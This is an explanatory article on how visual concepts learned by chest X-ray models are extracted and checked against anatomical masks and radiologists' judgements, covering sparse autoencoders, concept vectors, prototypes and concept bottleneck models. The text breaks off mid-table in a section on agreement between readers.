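# How clinicians and anatomical annotations are used to check the visual concepts learned by chest X-ray models

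## The chest radiograph, and what it means for a model to have learned a concept

A chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, is an image of the shadows that organs and bones cast when X-rays pass through the chest. It is one of the most common examinations in radiology, and hospitals hold enough of these images to train neural networks that detect disease, draft reports or outline organs. Training gives a network a task but does not specify which visual patterns it should use. The network forms unnamed internal quantities that rise and fall with recurring patterns in the images. Researchers try to find out what these quantities represent so that they can explain the network's output. They show radiologists the images on which a quantity is highest, compare those images with the wording of reports, and measure whether the quantity is high inside an outline of the heart, a lung or some other structure.

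### A projection of the chest

An X-ray beam weakens as it crosses the body, and a detector on the far side records what is left. Ye, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *RadGenome-Anatomy*, computed artificial radiographs from CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images) and described the weakening with the Beer–Lambert law. If a ray starts with intensity I₀ and arrives with intensity I, then

−log(I/I₀) = ∫ μ(l) dl,

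where μ(l) is the attenuation of the tissue at point l along the ray. Each pixel therefore holds a sum, and the sum keeps no record of the order in which the ray met its parts. A nodule in front of the heart and the same nodule behind it can leave nearly the same mark. One pixel can belong to a rib, a lung and the heart at once.

A border shows only where neighbouring tissues differ in density. Klein and Rosado-de-Christenson (2019), in *A Systematic Approach to Chest Radiographic Analysis*, distinguish five densities: gas, fat, water, calcium and metal. Gas looks black and metal looks white. Heart, muscle, blood and liver have roughly the density of water, so no line appears where two of them touch. The heart has a sharp edge against the air-filled lung, but that edge disappears if pneumonia fills the adjoining part of the lung. Radiologists call this the silhouette sign, though Radiology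 Masterclass, a British teaching site, suggests that "loss of silhouette" would be a better name.

Structures overlap on a chest radiograph, which hides much of the chest. In *Underestimation of lung regions on chest X-ray segmentation masks*, Bombiński, Szatkowski and colleagues (2024) flattened CT scans of 55 healthy people into artificial radiographs. Two radiologists outlined the lungs on the scans with the help of software, and by hand on the flat images, where they followed the usual practice of drawing along the edges of the heart, the diaphragm and other neighbouring structures. The flat outlines missed an average of 27.3% of the lung volume (22.8% of the right lung and 32.9% of the left). Yet the two radiologists' flat outlines matched each other closely, with a median overlap score of 0.97 out of 1. They agreed because they followed the same practice, so their agreement is not evidence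 that the outlines include the whole lung.

*SCAN* (2017), a paper on outlining organs automatically, states the usual rule: a pixel counts as lung if its ray passes through lung but not through the heart, the great vessels, the rest of the central chest or anything below the diaphragm. *FleXray* (2026) derives its outlines from CT, and with its threshold at 0 it marks every pixel whose ray touches any lung. Raising the threshold to 0.1 shrinks the outline to the lung that a reader can see. An anatomical mask, the set of pixels that someone assigns to one structure, therefore depends on which rule is used. A concept that responds to lung behind the heart would fall outside the lung mask under *SCAN*'s rule but inside it under *FleXray*'s with the threshold at 0.

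### What a frontal film shows

On a frontal film of a healthy adult, the lungs are two large dark fields. The mediastinum, the pale region between them, contains the heart, the great vessels, the windpipe and the gullet. The heart sits off centre, with its lower tip, the apex, towards the patient's left. The right atrium forms the heart's right edge, and the left ventricle forms most of its left edge. The mediastinum obscures the top and bottom borders, so anyone outlining the whole heart has to infer them.

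The diaphragm is the domed sheet of muscle beneath the lungs that separates the chest from the abdomen. Its right half usually stands slightly higher than its left, which Klein and Rosado-de-Christenson attribute to the heart's position on the left. The liver appears as a broad pale shadow under the right half. The stomach and spleen lie under the left half, and gas in the stomach frequently shows there as a dark bubble, according to Radiology Masterclass' *Chest X-ray Anatomy*. *Diagnosis of Dextrocardia with a Pictorial Rendition of Terminology and Diagnosis* notes that the bubble is occasionally absent, and that in people with situs inversus, a mirror-image arrangement of the organs, the liver is on the left and the stomach on the right.

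The film does not show the liver's upper border directly, because the diaphragm is thin, the liver lies right beneath it, and the two have nearly the same density. Smithuis and van Delden note in *Chest X-Ray* that the contour called the diaphragm is really the interface between air in the lungs and soft tissue in the abdomen. Annotators therefore take the right half of the diaphragm as the top of the liver. This is only approximate, because the contour marks the highest part of the dome and the lung continues below it at the back, so pixels just under the line can show both liver and lung. Fluid around the lung can also hide the line completely, which Klein and Rosado-de-Christenson say takes more than 500 mL.

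### Views and the display convention

Radiographers name a view after the direction of the X-ray beam. In a posteroanterior (PA) view, the standard one for a patient who can stand, the beam passes from back to front. In an anteroposterior (AP) view it passes from front to back, usually because the patient is too ill to stand. In a lateral view it passes from side to side, so the two lungs overlap in the image, but the reader can tell front from back. King's College London teaches that lateral views are becoming less common, though they still help to locate disease.

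The heart looks larger on an AP film than on a PA film. It sits at the front of the chest, so in the AP view it is farther from the detector and the diverging beam casts a wider shadow. In Radiology Masterclass' *Chest X-ray Quality*, the same patient's heart takes up about half the width of the chest on the AP film, the borderline for enlargement, but is clearly within the normal range on the PA film. A concept that seems to represent an enlarged heart may therefore partly track the view, and with it how ill the patient was.

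By convention, a frontal film is displayed as if the patient were facing the viewer, whichever way the beam travelled. The patient's right is therefore on the left of the image, the apex of the heart points towards the right, and the liver is at the lower left. The World Federation of Societies of Anaesthesiologists (WFSA) advises readers to first check that the film is the right way round. People naming a model's concepts can also mix up the two sides.

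### From an image to vectors

A neural network converts a radiograph into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes RAD-DINO, a Microsoft chest X-ray model trained on about 838,000 images without any reports. RAD-DINO divides an image of 518 × 518 pixels into 37 rows of 37 squares called patches, 1,369 in total, each 14 × 14 pixels. Each patch starts as a vector computed from its own pixels. Each layer of the network then updates every patch's vector with information from the other patches, so the final vector describes the patch in the context of the whole radiograph.

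The network also has one vector that doesn't correspond to any patch, the CLS token (for "classification"). It gathers information from all the patches and can serve as a summary of the entire image. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) describes how RAD-DINO trains both kinds of vector using two copies of the network, a "student" and a "teacher". For one part of the training objective, the student must match the teacher's CLS token. For another, some patches are hidden from the student, and it must reproduce the teacher's vectors for them.

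Which vectors a system keeps depends on its purpose. The reporting system in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) discards the whole-image vector (the CLS token) and keeps the 1,369 patch vectors. This choice matters a lot for comparisons with anatomy, because each patch vector has a position in the film. A whole-image vector can indicate that a film contains a pacemaker, but has no built-in position for it. Pérez-García and colleagues picked a patch on a lung nodule in one patient's film, and the most similar patches in another patient's film fell on the matching finding. They chose the example by hand, so it shows that such matching is possible but not how often it works. A patch vector's position is also less exact than it looks, because the vector contains information from elsewhere in the film.

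The same team could predict patients' sex and age more accurately from RAD-DINO's vectors than from those of models trained with reports. Radiology reports generally don't mention sex or age, so some of what a model encodes may be missing from the text that researchers use to name its concepts.

### Concepts, activations and saliency maps

A learned concept is a direction, unit or component inside a trained model that responds to some recurring visual pattern and carries no name until someone gives it one. Its activation is the number that expresses how strongly it responds to a given image. For a concept that is a direction w, and an image with vector x, the simplest activation is the dot product

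w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

which, for vectors of a given length, is largest when x points the same way as w. With a whole-image vector this yields one number per film. With RAD-DINO's patch vectors it yields 1,369 numbers, which form a coarse 37 × 37 map that researchers can lay over an outline of the heart or the liver.

Some evidence that a small number of concepts can carry much of what a model encodes comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few active features drawn from a large set. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), ten features recovered 87.8% of the performance that the full vectors gave on later tasks. That figure measures how compactly the features store useful information, not whether each feature matches something a radiologist would recognise. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*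 (2024) proposed that features do match such concepts in chest radiographs, a hard case because the images look so alike.

A saliency map is a heat map over the image that is meant to mark the pixels that influenced the model's output, such as its score for pneumonia. A map of a concept's activation instead shows where the concept is active, whether or not the output depends on it.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

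*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, separates two qualities of an explanation that people often confuse. Plausibility is how sensible the explanation looks to a clinician. Faithfulness is how well it describes what the model computes.

Pneumothorax, a collection of air between the lung and the chest wall, illustrates the difference between a faithful explanation and a plausible one. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, and some models that appeared to detect pneumothorax had learned to detect the drain. The drain is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of disease. For such a model, a heat map centred on the drain would be faithful to the model but implausible to a radiologist. A heat map along the edge of the collapsed lung would look plausible but misrepresent what the model had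 learned. The review treats this plausible but unfaithful map as arguably the greater concern, because nobody can tell it from a genuine explanation by looking at it.

The review also describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues progressively replaced a network's learned parameters with random ones. Several widely used saliency methods kept producing similar heat maps, so those maps did not show what the network had learned. They apparently followed edges and textures in the image instead.

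Comparing an explanation with an anatomical mask replaces a clinician's impression with a measurement of how well the explanation matches the patient's anatomy. This does not by itself test faithfulness, which is whether the explanation reflects the model's computation.

### Four claims about a concept

Suppose a concept's activation is highest at the lower left of frontal films, and a researcher proposes to call it "liver". The most modest claim is that the concept responds to a pattern. Evidence for this is fairly easy to collect. Films with high activation should share something visible that films with low activation lack, and this should hold on films the researcher did not use to identify the pattern.

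The claim that the pattern is a named structure, in this case the liver, is stronger. The right half of the diaphragm, the lowest part of the right lung and the lower-left corner of the film are all close to the liver, so a concept that tracked any of them could overlap a liver mask. To find out which of these the concept tracks, a researcher needs films on which the possible answers lead to different predictions. In a patient with situs inversus, for example, the liver is no longer near the lower-left corner, so the researcher can distinguish a concept that tracks the liver from one that tracks the corner.

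Even a correct name for a concept does not show that the model uses it. A concept may match the liver perfectly and have no effect on the pneumonia score. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires that people can understand an explanation, that controlled experiments can test it, and that it allows precise intervention in the model's behaviour. A name helps people understand the concept, but to show that the model uses it, a researcher has to change the concept and observe whether the output changes.

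The hardest claim to support is that knowing all this helps a clinician, and only a study of clinicians can show it. A faithful explanation may be too slow to read or irrelevant to the clinician's decision. According to the review, explanations can also do harm by reinforcing automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's output despite contrary evidence.

Each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. For example, a model can use a concept that nobody has managed to name. Until recently, researchers rarely measured the quality of explanations formally. The review cites a survey of 490 deep-learning studies in radiology published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included some method of explanation, and one formally measured the explanation's quality.

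## How visual concepts are extracted from a chest X-ray model

A researcher has to extract a concept from the model's vectors before anyone can name it or compare it with an outline of the heart. Sparse autoencoders find concepts without labels, while concept vectors start from a concept that a person has already chosen. Prototype networks, latent-factor models and concept bottleneck models build the concepts into the model itself. Only some of these methods locate a concept on the X-ray, which is necessary for comparing it with an anatomical mask.

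### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

The simplest candidates for concepts are neurons, the individual numbers in a vector. RAD-DINO's whole-image vector has 768 of them, and a researcher could collect the X-rays on which one neuron is highest and look for what they have in common. This often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* draws on two hypotheses about neural networks. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction in its vector space. Under the superposition hypothesis, it represents many more concepts than that space has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular and they overlap. The network can still work despite this overlap because any one film contains only a few of the concepts.

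Suppose a model has just two neurons and represents three concepts in these directions:

- enlarged heart: (−1, 0)
- pacemaker: (0.6, 0.8)
- curved spine: (0.6, −0.8)

A film with only a pacemaker and a film with only a curved spine each raise the first neuron's activation by 0.6. Each concept still has a distinct direction, but the films that activate this neuron most would be a mixture of the two, so anyone trying to name the neuron would not find a common pattern.

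### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from the vectors alone. Its input is a vector x of n numbers from a model that has already finished training. The encoder converts x into m feature activations, where m is usually much larger than n:

h(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc).

W_enc is a table of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

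x̂ = W_dec h(x) + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of directions weighted by their activations, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h(x)‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the activations multiplied by a chosen number λ. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

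In the two-neuron example, let the encoder and decoder both use the three directions above, with all constants at zero. The vector x = (1.2, 1.6) gives these activations:

- enlarged heart: −1 × 1.2 + 0 × 1.6 = −1.2, which becomes 0
- pacemaker: 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2
- curved spine: 0.6 × 1.2 − 0.8 × 1.6 = −0.56, which becomes 0

The decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), an exact reconstruction, and the loss is 2λ. The same vector equals 1.2 times the enlarged-heart direction, plus 3 times the pacemaker direction, plus the curved-spine direction. That sum is also exact, but its activations add up to 5.2, so its loss is 5.2λ. Three directions in two dimensions allow infinitely many such sums, and the penalty favours the one with a single active feature. Using this penalty relies on the assumption that a film contains few concepts, which the training does not test.

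Overlap distorts the activations when concepts occur together. A film with both an enlarged heart and a pacemaker, each at strength 1, has the vector (−0.4, 0.8). The encoder detects both concepts but gives each an activation of 0.4 instead of 1, so the reconstruction is (−0.16, 0.32).

The penalty also lowers activations when only one feature is present. If the pacemaker feature has activation a, the loss for the vector (1.2, 1.6) is (2 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best activation is 1.9, although the true strength is 2. Gated autoencoders reduce this shrinkage by using one part of the encoder to decide which features are active and another, free of the penalty, to estimate their strength. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* adapted this design to turn RAD-DINO's 768 numbers into 49,152 features, of which about 14 are active on an average film. Other designs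 drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. Matryoshka autoencoders also train small subsets of the features to reconstruct the vector on their own, so that the subsets capture coarse patterns and the remaining features add detail.

A good reconstruction does not show that the features mean anything. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* demonstrated this on CT and MRI images with BiomedParse, a medical imaging model, and an untrained copy with random weights. The autoencoders reproduced 59% to 92% of the variation in the untrained copy's vectors, which overlaps with the 89% to 94% for the trained model. The difference appeared when the researchers used the features to recognise anatomy. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The untrained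 copy's features reached at most 0.65, while the trained model's full vectors reached 0.91.

Transcoders are a variant of sparse autoencoders that predict a different vector from the one they receive. In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained 100 transcoders to predict the internal vectors of a disease classifier, so that the features would relate to diagnosis. Each transcoder had 15,000 features and kept the 32 most active for each input. The team selected about 5,000 patterns from the resulting 1.5 million candidates, based on their consistency, frequency and clinical relevance. Each input joined a vector for the whole image to one for the radiology report's text, so a feature could respond to the report's wording without a matching pattern in the image. The team had not yet named the patterns or shown radiologists explanations based on them.

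### When a sparse feature has a location

A feature can be located in an image only if it comes from a vector that represents a particular part of that image. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* used whole-image vectors, and Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, kept only the last of the 1,369 image vectors for each radiograph, so neither method produces a map of where a feature is active. *CFM* (2026) encodes every patch vector separately, in a model of everyday photographs. Doing the same with RAD-DINO's patch vectors would produce an activation map for each feature.

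Patch-level features do not necessarily correspond to parts that people would name. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extracted such features from an aircraft classifier and found that they only partly matched human-defined parts and could still be polysemantic.

A feature may also be active on one patch because of something elsewhere in the image, since each patch's vector includes information from other patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied this in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, using CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with their captions. One feature, which they labelled "despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. They traced the activation back through the network and found that it came mainly from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. To check such traces, they started from a blank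 image and restored patches in order of importance. The activation returned faster when they ranked the patches by the trace than when they ranked them by how active the feature was on each patch.

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by eye and counted those whose active patches did not match the image regions that caused the activation. Such features were rare in the early layers but made up about 14% in layer 22, near the end of the network. They judged the matches subjectively and used photographs, so the rate for chest radiographs could be quite different. Still, a feature active over the left lung might depend on the border of the heart, and its activation map alone would not be enough to detect this.

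### Concept vectors

A concept activation vector is a direction that represents a named concept among a model's internal vectors. To find it, the researcher collects images that show the concept and images that do not, runs them through the model, and fits a linear classifier to the resulting vectors. The classifier computes w · x + b, where x is an image's vector, and classifies the image as showing the concept if the result is positive. The vector w, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups, is the concept's direction.

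The direction w captures whatever separates the two groups of images. If images with an enlarged heart also show pacemakers more often than the others, part of w may represent pacemakers.

In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) fitted directions in the vector space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an X-ray into a vector and reconstructs the X-ray from it. They fitted each direction using 250 X-rays that a dataset labelled with a finding and 250 without that label. They then added the direction to an X-ray's vector, reconstructed the X-ray with the finding exaggerated, and marked the pixels that had changed. They compared these pixels with the annotated location of the finding using intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

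The baseline, Latent Shift, changes the vector in the direction that raises a disease classifier's score. The table compares its IoU with that of concept vectors averaged over several sets of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

| Finding | Latent Shift | Averaged NIH concept vector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Enlarged heart | 0.286 | 0.363 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.143 | 0.050 |
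| Mass | 0.141 | 0.064 |
| Atelectasis (collapse of part or all of a lung) | 0.096 | 0.039 |
| Nodule | 0.009 | 0.0004 |

The concept vector beat the baseline only for an enlarged heart, and even this depended on the dataset. An averaged vector from CheXpert, a collection of chest radiographs from Stanford, scored 0.219 for that finding, below the baseline. Maksudov and colleagues suggest that the vector did worse on small findings because the autoencoder redraws small details poorly, and because these findings occur in many parts of the lung, while an enlarged heart is always in roughly the same place. The second reason fits the method, which adds the same direction to every film.

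They also compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Atelectasis directions from different batches of NIH films had an average similarity of 0.27. This is well above the average of about 0 for random vectors, but it means that the direction depends heavily on which 500 films are used. Averaging several directions removed most of this variation, raising the similarity within the NIH data to 0.97. The similarity between NIH and CheXpert rose only to 0.41, so the directions from the two datasets still differed greatly.

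A direction can also come from text. In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) passed sentences from radiology reports through CLIP, which represents text and images as vectors in the same space. They then used a learned linear map to convert each text vector into a direction in the chest X-ray model. Once they had trained the map, they could get a direction for a new concept from a sentence, without example images. The conversion can introduce errors, so an odd result may come from the map rather than the chest X-ray model.

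Nicolson and colleagues tested the method by deliberately biasing a model's training data. They removed every patient who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so that the model could use devices as a shortcut for detecting atelectasis. After training, they ranked sentences by how strongly the model's atelectasis score responded to each sentence's direction. Of the top 50 sentences, 44 mentioned support devices, compared with 13 for a model trained on the ordinary data. The method thus detected a strong bias that the researchers already knew about. The 13 sentences are harder to interpret because they could reflect a weaker bias in the ordinary data or errors in the method.

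Concept vectors, like sparse features, have a location in the image only if they apply to patch vectors. The concept vectors from TextCAVs have no outline, and those from Maksudov and colleagues get one only when the autoencoder redraws the X-ray.

### Prototypes

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing its parts with stored examples, called prototypes. In ProtoPNet, a standard version from 2019, the first layers convert the image into a grid of vectors, one for each location. Each prototype is a vector of the same length, and the network compares it with the vector at every location. The network keeps the highest similarity for each prototype and computes the score for each disease as a weighted sum of these values.

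To make the prototypes visible to people, ProtoPNet replaces each one with the vector of the most similar patch in the training images, usually searching only images of the class that the prototype represents. A clinician can then view this patch next to the best-matching patch in a new X-ray. For each prototype, the method outputs a similarity value and the position of the match.

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalPatchNet*, trained ProtoPNet on CheXpert with its default settings and tested it on 668 films with 14 possible labels. The average AUROC was 0.502, or practically guessing. They put forward three likely reasons:

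- ProtoPNet's training assumes that each image belongs to one class, so a patch that supports one class counts against the others. Chest films often have several labels, and the same region can be evidence for both an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs.
- The network keeps only the best match for each prototype. Some findings are spread over a large area or depend on context, as an enlarged heart does on the size of the chest. Prototypes may then settle on ribs, lettering or devices that appear in films with and without the disease.
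- Each class has a fixed number of prototypes, but some findings are rare. Prototypes for a rare finding may end up matching the background.

Wienholt and colleagues did not test these reasons separately. They also tried PIPNet, a related network with 768 prototypes, which produced usable predictions for only 2 of the 14 labels. They could not test XProtoNet, a prototype network designed for chest radiographs, because its code was not public. Their results suggest that the standard networks should not be used unchanged, but a version adapted to films with several labels might still work.

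MedicalPatchNet cuts a chest X-ray into 64 squares, classifies each square separately, and averages the scores. It does not use prototypes. Each score depends only on the pixels inside its square, whereas the activation of a patch vector in RAD-DINO or CLIP can also depend on the rest of the image. The average AUROC for ten findings was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a network that processed the whole image at once. Pneumonia was an exception, with an AUROC of 0.815 for squares of 64 × 64 pixels and 0.906 for squares of 256 × 256. The scores show which squares contain evidence for a disease, but not which visual pattern inside a square provides it.

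### Latent factors

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a set of numbers called latent factors, and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. Training keeps the factors close to a chosen probability distribution. To find out what a factor represents, a researcher changes it in small steps while holding the others fixed, and decodes an image at each step. If only the heart grows, the factor seems to represent heart size. If the heart, shoulders and lungs all change together, the factor mixes several patterns.

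In *Learning disentangled representations for explainable chest X-ray classification using Dirichlet VAEs*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2023) compared two distributions for the factors a model learns from X-rays. The usual choice, a Gaussian distribution, tends to spread information over many factors. They set the alternative, a Dirichlet distribution, to favour a few large factors and many small ones. They trained both models, each with 1,024 factors, on CheXpert films together with four simple classifiers, one each for no finding, lung opacity, fluid around the lung, and support devices.

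For a correctly classified film, Harkness and colleagues varied the factor that most influenced the classifier's output and mapped how much each pixel changed. In the Dirichlet model, the factors for fluid around the lung mostly changed the lower lungs and the outline of the diaphragm, where such fluid usually collects. In the Gaussian model, the changes were spread across the film, and the collarbones, shoulders and mediastinum often moved together. The two models classified about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74 for fluid around the lung, so their classification performance barely reflected this difference.

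Some factors in the Dirichlet model also changed written annotations, support devices or the position of the shoulders, which suggests that the classifiers partly relied on these. The team judged all the maps by eye and left out films with more than one of the labels, so it did not measure how well the factors match anatomical outlines or separate findings that occur together.

### Concept bottleneck models

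In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts before training. One part of the model predicts them from the image, and another computes the diagnosis from these predictions:

image → concept probabilities → diagnosis.

*Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) describes a model of this kind called XpertCausal. An image network outputs probabilities for 11 concepts, including mass, consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) and enlarged heart. A second stage turns these into probabilities for five conditions, such as pneumonia and heart failure, and a sixth label, "no relevant finding". The training labels for the concepts were taken from phrases in radiology reports with the help of lists that radiologists had drawn up. A phrase such as "enlarged heart" becomes a yes-or-no label for the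 whole film, with no location.

Many bottleneck models, including XpertXAI, which Rafferty and colleagues used as their baseline, learn rules that lead from concepts to diseases. XpertCausal represents how diseases produce concepts. A radiologist filled in a table that marks the link between each disease and each concept as strong, weak or absent. The model then computes the probability of concept k, given the diseases present, as

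P(cₖ = 1 | y) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) ∏ⱼ (1 − ηⱼₖ),

where the product runs over the diseases that are present, ηⱼₖ is the strength of the link from disease j to the concept, and λₖ (unrelated to the sparsity penalty) allows for other causes. Suppose λₖ is 0.05 for lung opacities, and the links from pneumonia and heart failure are 0.5 and 0.4. A patient with both diseases then has opacities with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.715. To make a diagnosis, the model reverses the calculation with Bayes' rule and compares all possible combinations of diseases.

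XpertCausal reached an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.763 for a version that learned every link from data and 0.736 for XpertXAI. All three used the same image network, so the gain came from the step between concepts and diagnosis and is not evidence that the network recognises the concepts in the right part of the X-ray.

The bottleneck makes the diagnosis depend on the concept probabilities, but it does not control which pixels those probabilities depend on. For example, a pacemaker wire could raise the "enlarged heart" probability. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) describes a test for this problem on bird photographs in which people had marked the position of each body part. Across eight image networks, the strongest evidence for most concepts was not near the body part the concept named. This happens because training rewards a correct concept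 label regardless of which region the network used. The same is true of training on chest films, although the images are very different.

### Where the region for an anatomical check comes from

A researcher can compare a concept with a mask of the heart or lungs only if the concept has a region on the X-ray. A feature from a whole-image vector has no region, so a second method has to assign one, and that method can be wrong even if the feature is sound. The other kinds of concept have comparable weaknesses.

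| Concept | Source of its region | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse feature from a whole-image vector | A generative model redraws the film with the feature changed | The generative model may change other structures too |
| Sparse feature from patch vectors | The feature's own activation map | The activation may depend on other patches |
| Concept vector in an autoencoder | Difference between the original and redrawn films | The decoder may be unable to draw small findings |
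| Prototype | The best-matching location | One location cannot cover an extended finding |
| Latent factor | Pixels that change as the factor varies | One factor may alter several structures |
| Concept bottleneck output | A saliency map for the concept's probability | The map may follow edges instead of what the network learned |

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to find image regions for its features. The model was trained to redraw chest films from RAD-DINO's whole-image vectors. The researchers raised or lowered one feature, rebuilt the vector, generated a new film, and compared it with the original. They showed this for a pacemaker feature and an enlarged-heart feature. The resulting region marks what the generator changed. If pacemakers and large hearts often appear together in the training data, the generator might enlarge the heart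 when it adds a pacemaker. The region would then overlap the heart mask even if the feature responds only to the pacemaker.

A valid concept can also score poorly. Maksudov and colleagues' concept vector for nodules had almost no overlap with the annotated nodules. The vector may not represent nodules, or it may represent them while the autoencoder cannot render them. Either problem would produce an IoU close to zero, so researchers cannot use it to decide whether to reject the concept or look for a better decoder.

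A high overlap is also not enough to show that the second method is reliable. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every film with a fracture carries the marker "R" and every other film carries "L", and a model that relies only on these letters. An explanation method that highlights bones at random would sometimes hit a fracture, so it would score better against the radiologists' outlines than a method that correctly highlights only the letters.

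## How radiologists name and judge the concepts

An extracted concept is only a direction or a number until someone names it by looking at the films that activate it. Some teams show radiologists these films after training and ask what the films have in common. Others have a radiologist choose the names before training and then teach a network to predict them. In both cases, the way a team collects and counts the judgements can make a model look easier to understand than it is.

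### Choosing which concepts and films to show

Suppose a team wants to know how many of a sparse autoencoder's 2,000 features a radiologist can name. Reviewing them all would take too long, so the team draws 50 at random. If the radiologist names 35, the share of nameable features in the full set is probably between 56% and 81%. If the team instead picks the 50 features that look clearest, the radiologist might name 48, but the team would learn almost nothing about the other 1,950.

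The expert panel in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) discussed only attributes that had been selected by hand. The team, mostly from Google, generated altered eye photographs and chest films to show the panel which visual attributes changed a classifier's output. An algorithm cut several thousand candidate attributes to about ten per classifier. The panel did not have time for all of these, so one expert in each field chose which to discuss, based on whether a change was clearly visible, duplicated another, or looked physiologically plausible. This selection left out the attributes that are hardest to interpret, so the panel's results cannot show how often experts could interpret an unselected set.

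A team can also rank concepts by their influence on the diagnosis and show radiologists only the strongest. This makes sense if the aim is to explain the diagnosis, but the success rate then applies only to the top-ranked concepts.

The team also has to choose which films to show the reader for each concept. The simplest choice is the ten with the highest activation. Suppose all ten show a pacemaker, and the reader writes "pacemaker". The same feature might also respond to chest drains and monitoring leads at lower activations, in which case "medical device" would be a better name. The reader would see this if the team also included films from the middle and bottom of the feature's active range.

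Films on which the feature is inactive help rule out other names. If the top ten all come from intensive care, they probably share tubes and an AP view as well as the pacemaker. To find out which of these the feature responds to, the radiologist needs to see intensive-care films with the tubes and the AP view but no pacemaker. Inactive films drawn at random are less useful, since most differ from the top ten in all three ways.

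The team can then test the name on new films. It shows the reader ten pairs, each with one film that activates the feature and one that does not, and asks the reader to use the name to pick the active film. Someone who guesses gets five right on average, and nine or more only about 1% of the time. The test also exposes vague names such as "abnormal lung", which sounds correct because it fits nearly any set of films from sick patients, but does not help the reader pick the active film.

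### Heat maps, word lists and the option to reject a concept

A heat map of the concept's activation can help a reader notice a small nodule they would otherwise miss, but it can also influence the name they give the concept. If the bright area covers the heart, the reader will probably name something about the heart, even if the feature responds to a wire that crosses it. The activation may even be caused by another part of the image, as Han, Kim and Kwak found for photographs. One precaution is to ask for a name without the map, then show the map and ask again. If many names change, the map strongly influences the names readers give.

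Radiologists can name a concept freely or choose a name from a list. Free naming allows unexpected answers, but someone then has to decide whether "cardiomegaly", "enlarged heart" and "prominent cardiac silhouette" count as the same name. A lenient judge will report more agreement than a strict one. A fixed list avoids this problem, but radiologists may settle for the closest entry when none fits. A list of diseases, for example, has no entry for a dark exposure or raised shoulders.

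Readers also need the option to reject a concept as uninterpretable. Without it, every concept gets a name, and the success rate is 100% whatever the model has learned. A separate option for mixed concepts is useful when, for example, half of the films show pacemakers and the other half show curved spines. The reader understands these films, but no single name fits them all.

### Blinding

A radiologist who knows that a concept raises the pneumonia score will tend to look for signs of pneumonia. Hiding the model's output prevents this. Lang and colleagues usually showed their panel of medical experts how each attribute changed the prediction, but the experts did not at first know the direction for one attribute in the eye photographs, the thickness of a pale ring around the cornea. The ring becomes more common with age, and diabetes control tends to worsen over time. The experts therefore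 expected a thicker ring to raise the predicted probability of poorly controlled diabetes, but it lowered the probability.

The panel then found an explanation for the opposite result. The photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were relatively healthy. Plots of the data supported this explanation, which may well be correct. But the experts had found a plausible reason for each direction, so finding one is weak evidence that they have understood an attribute.

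A team can also test how often a radiologist sees a pattern where there is none. It mixes the sets of films for the model's concepts with sets drawn at random, and asks the radiologist to name them all without knowing which are which. If the radiologist names 35 of the 50 concepts (70%) but also 15 of the 50 random sets (30%), the 70% looks much less impressive.

### Measuring agreement between two readers

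A second radiologist working without seeing the first one's answers can show whether a concept's name depends on one person's habits. The team should compare the two sets of answers before the radiologists discuss them, because one may persuade the other to agree.

Suppose two readers judge the 50 features from the earlier example. They agree that 30 are interpretable and that 10 are not, and they split evenly on the remaining 10:

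| | Reader B: interpretable | Reader B: uninterpretable |
|---|---:|---:|
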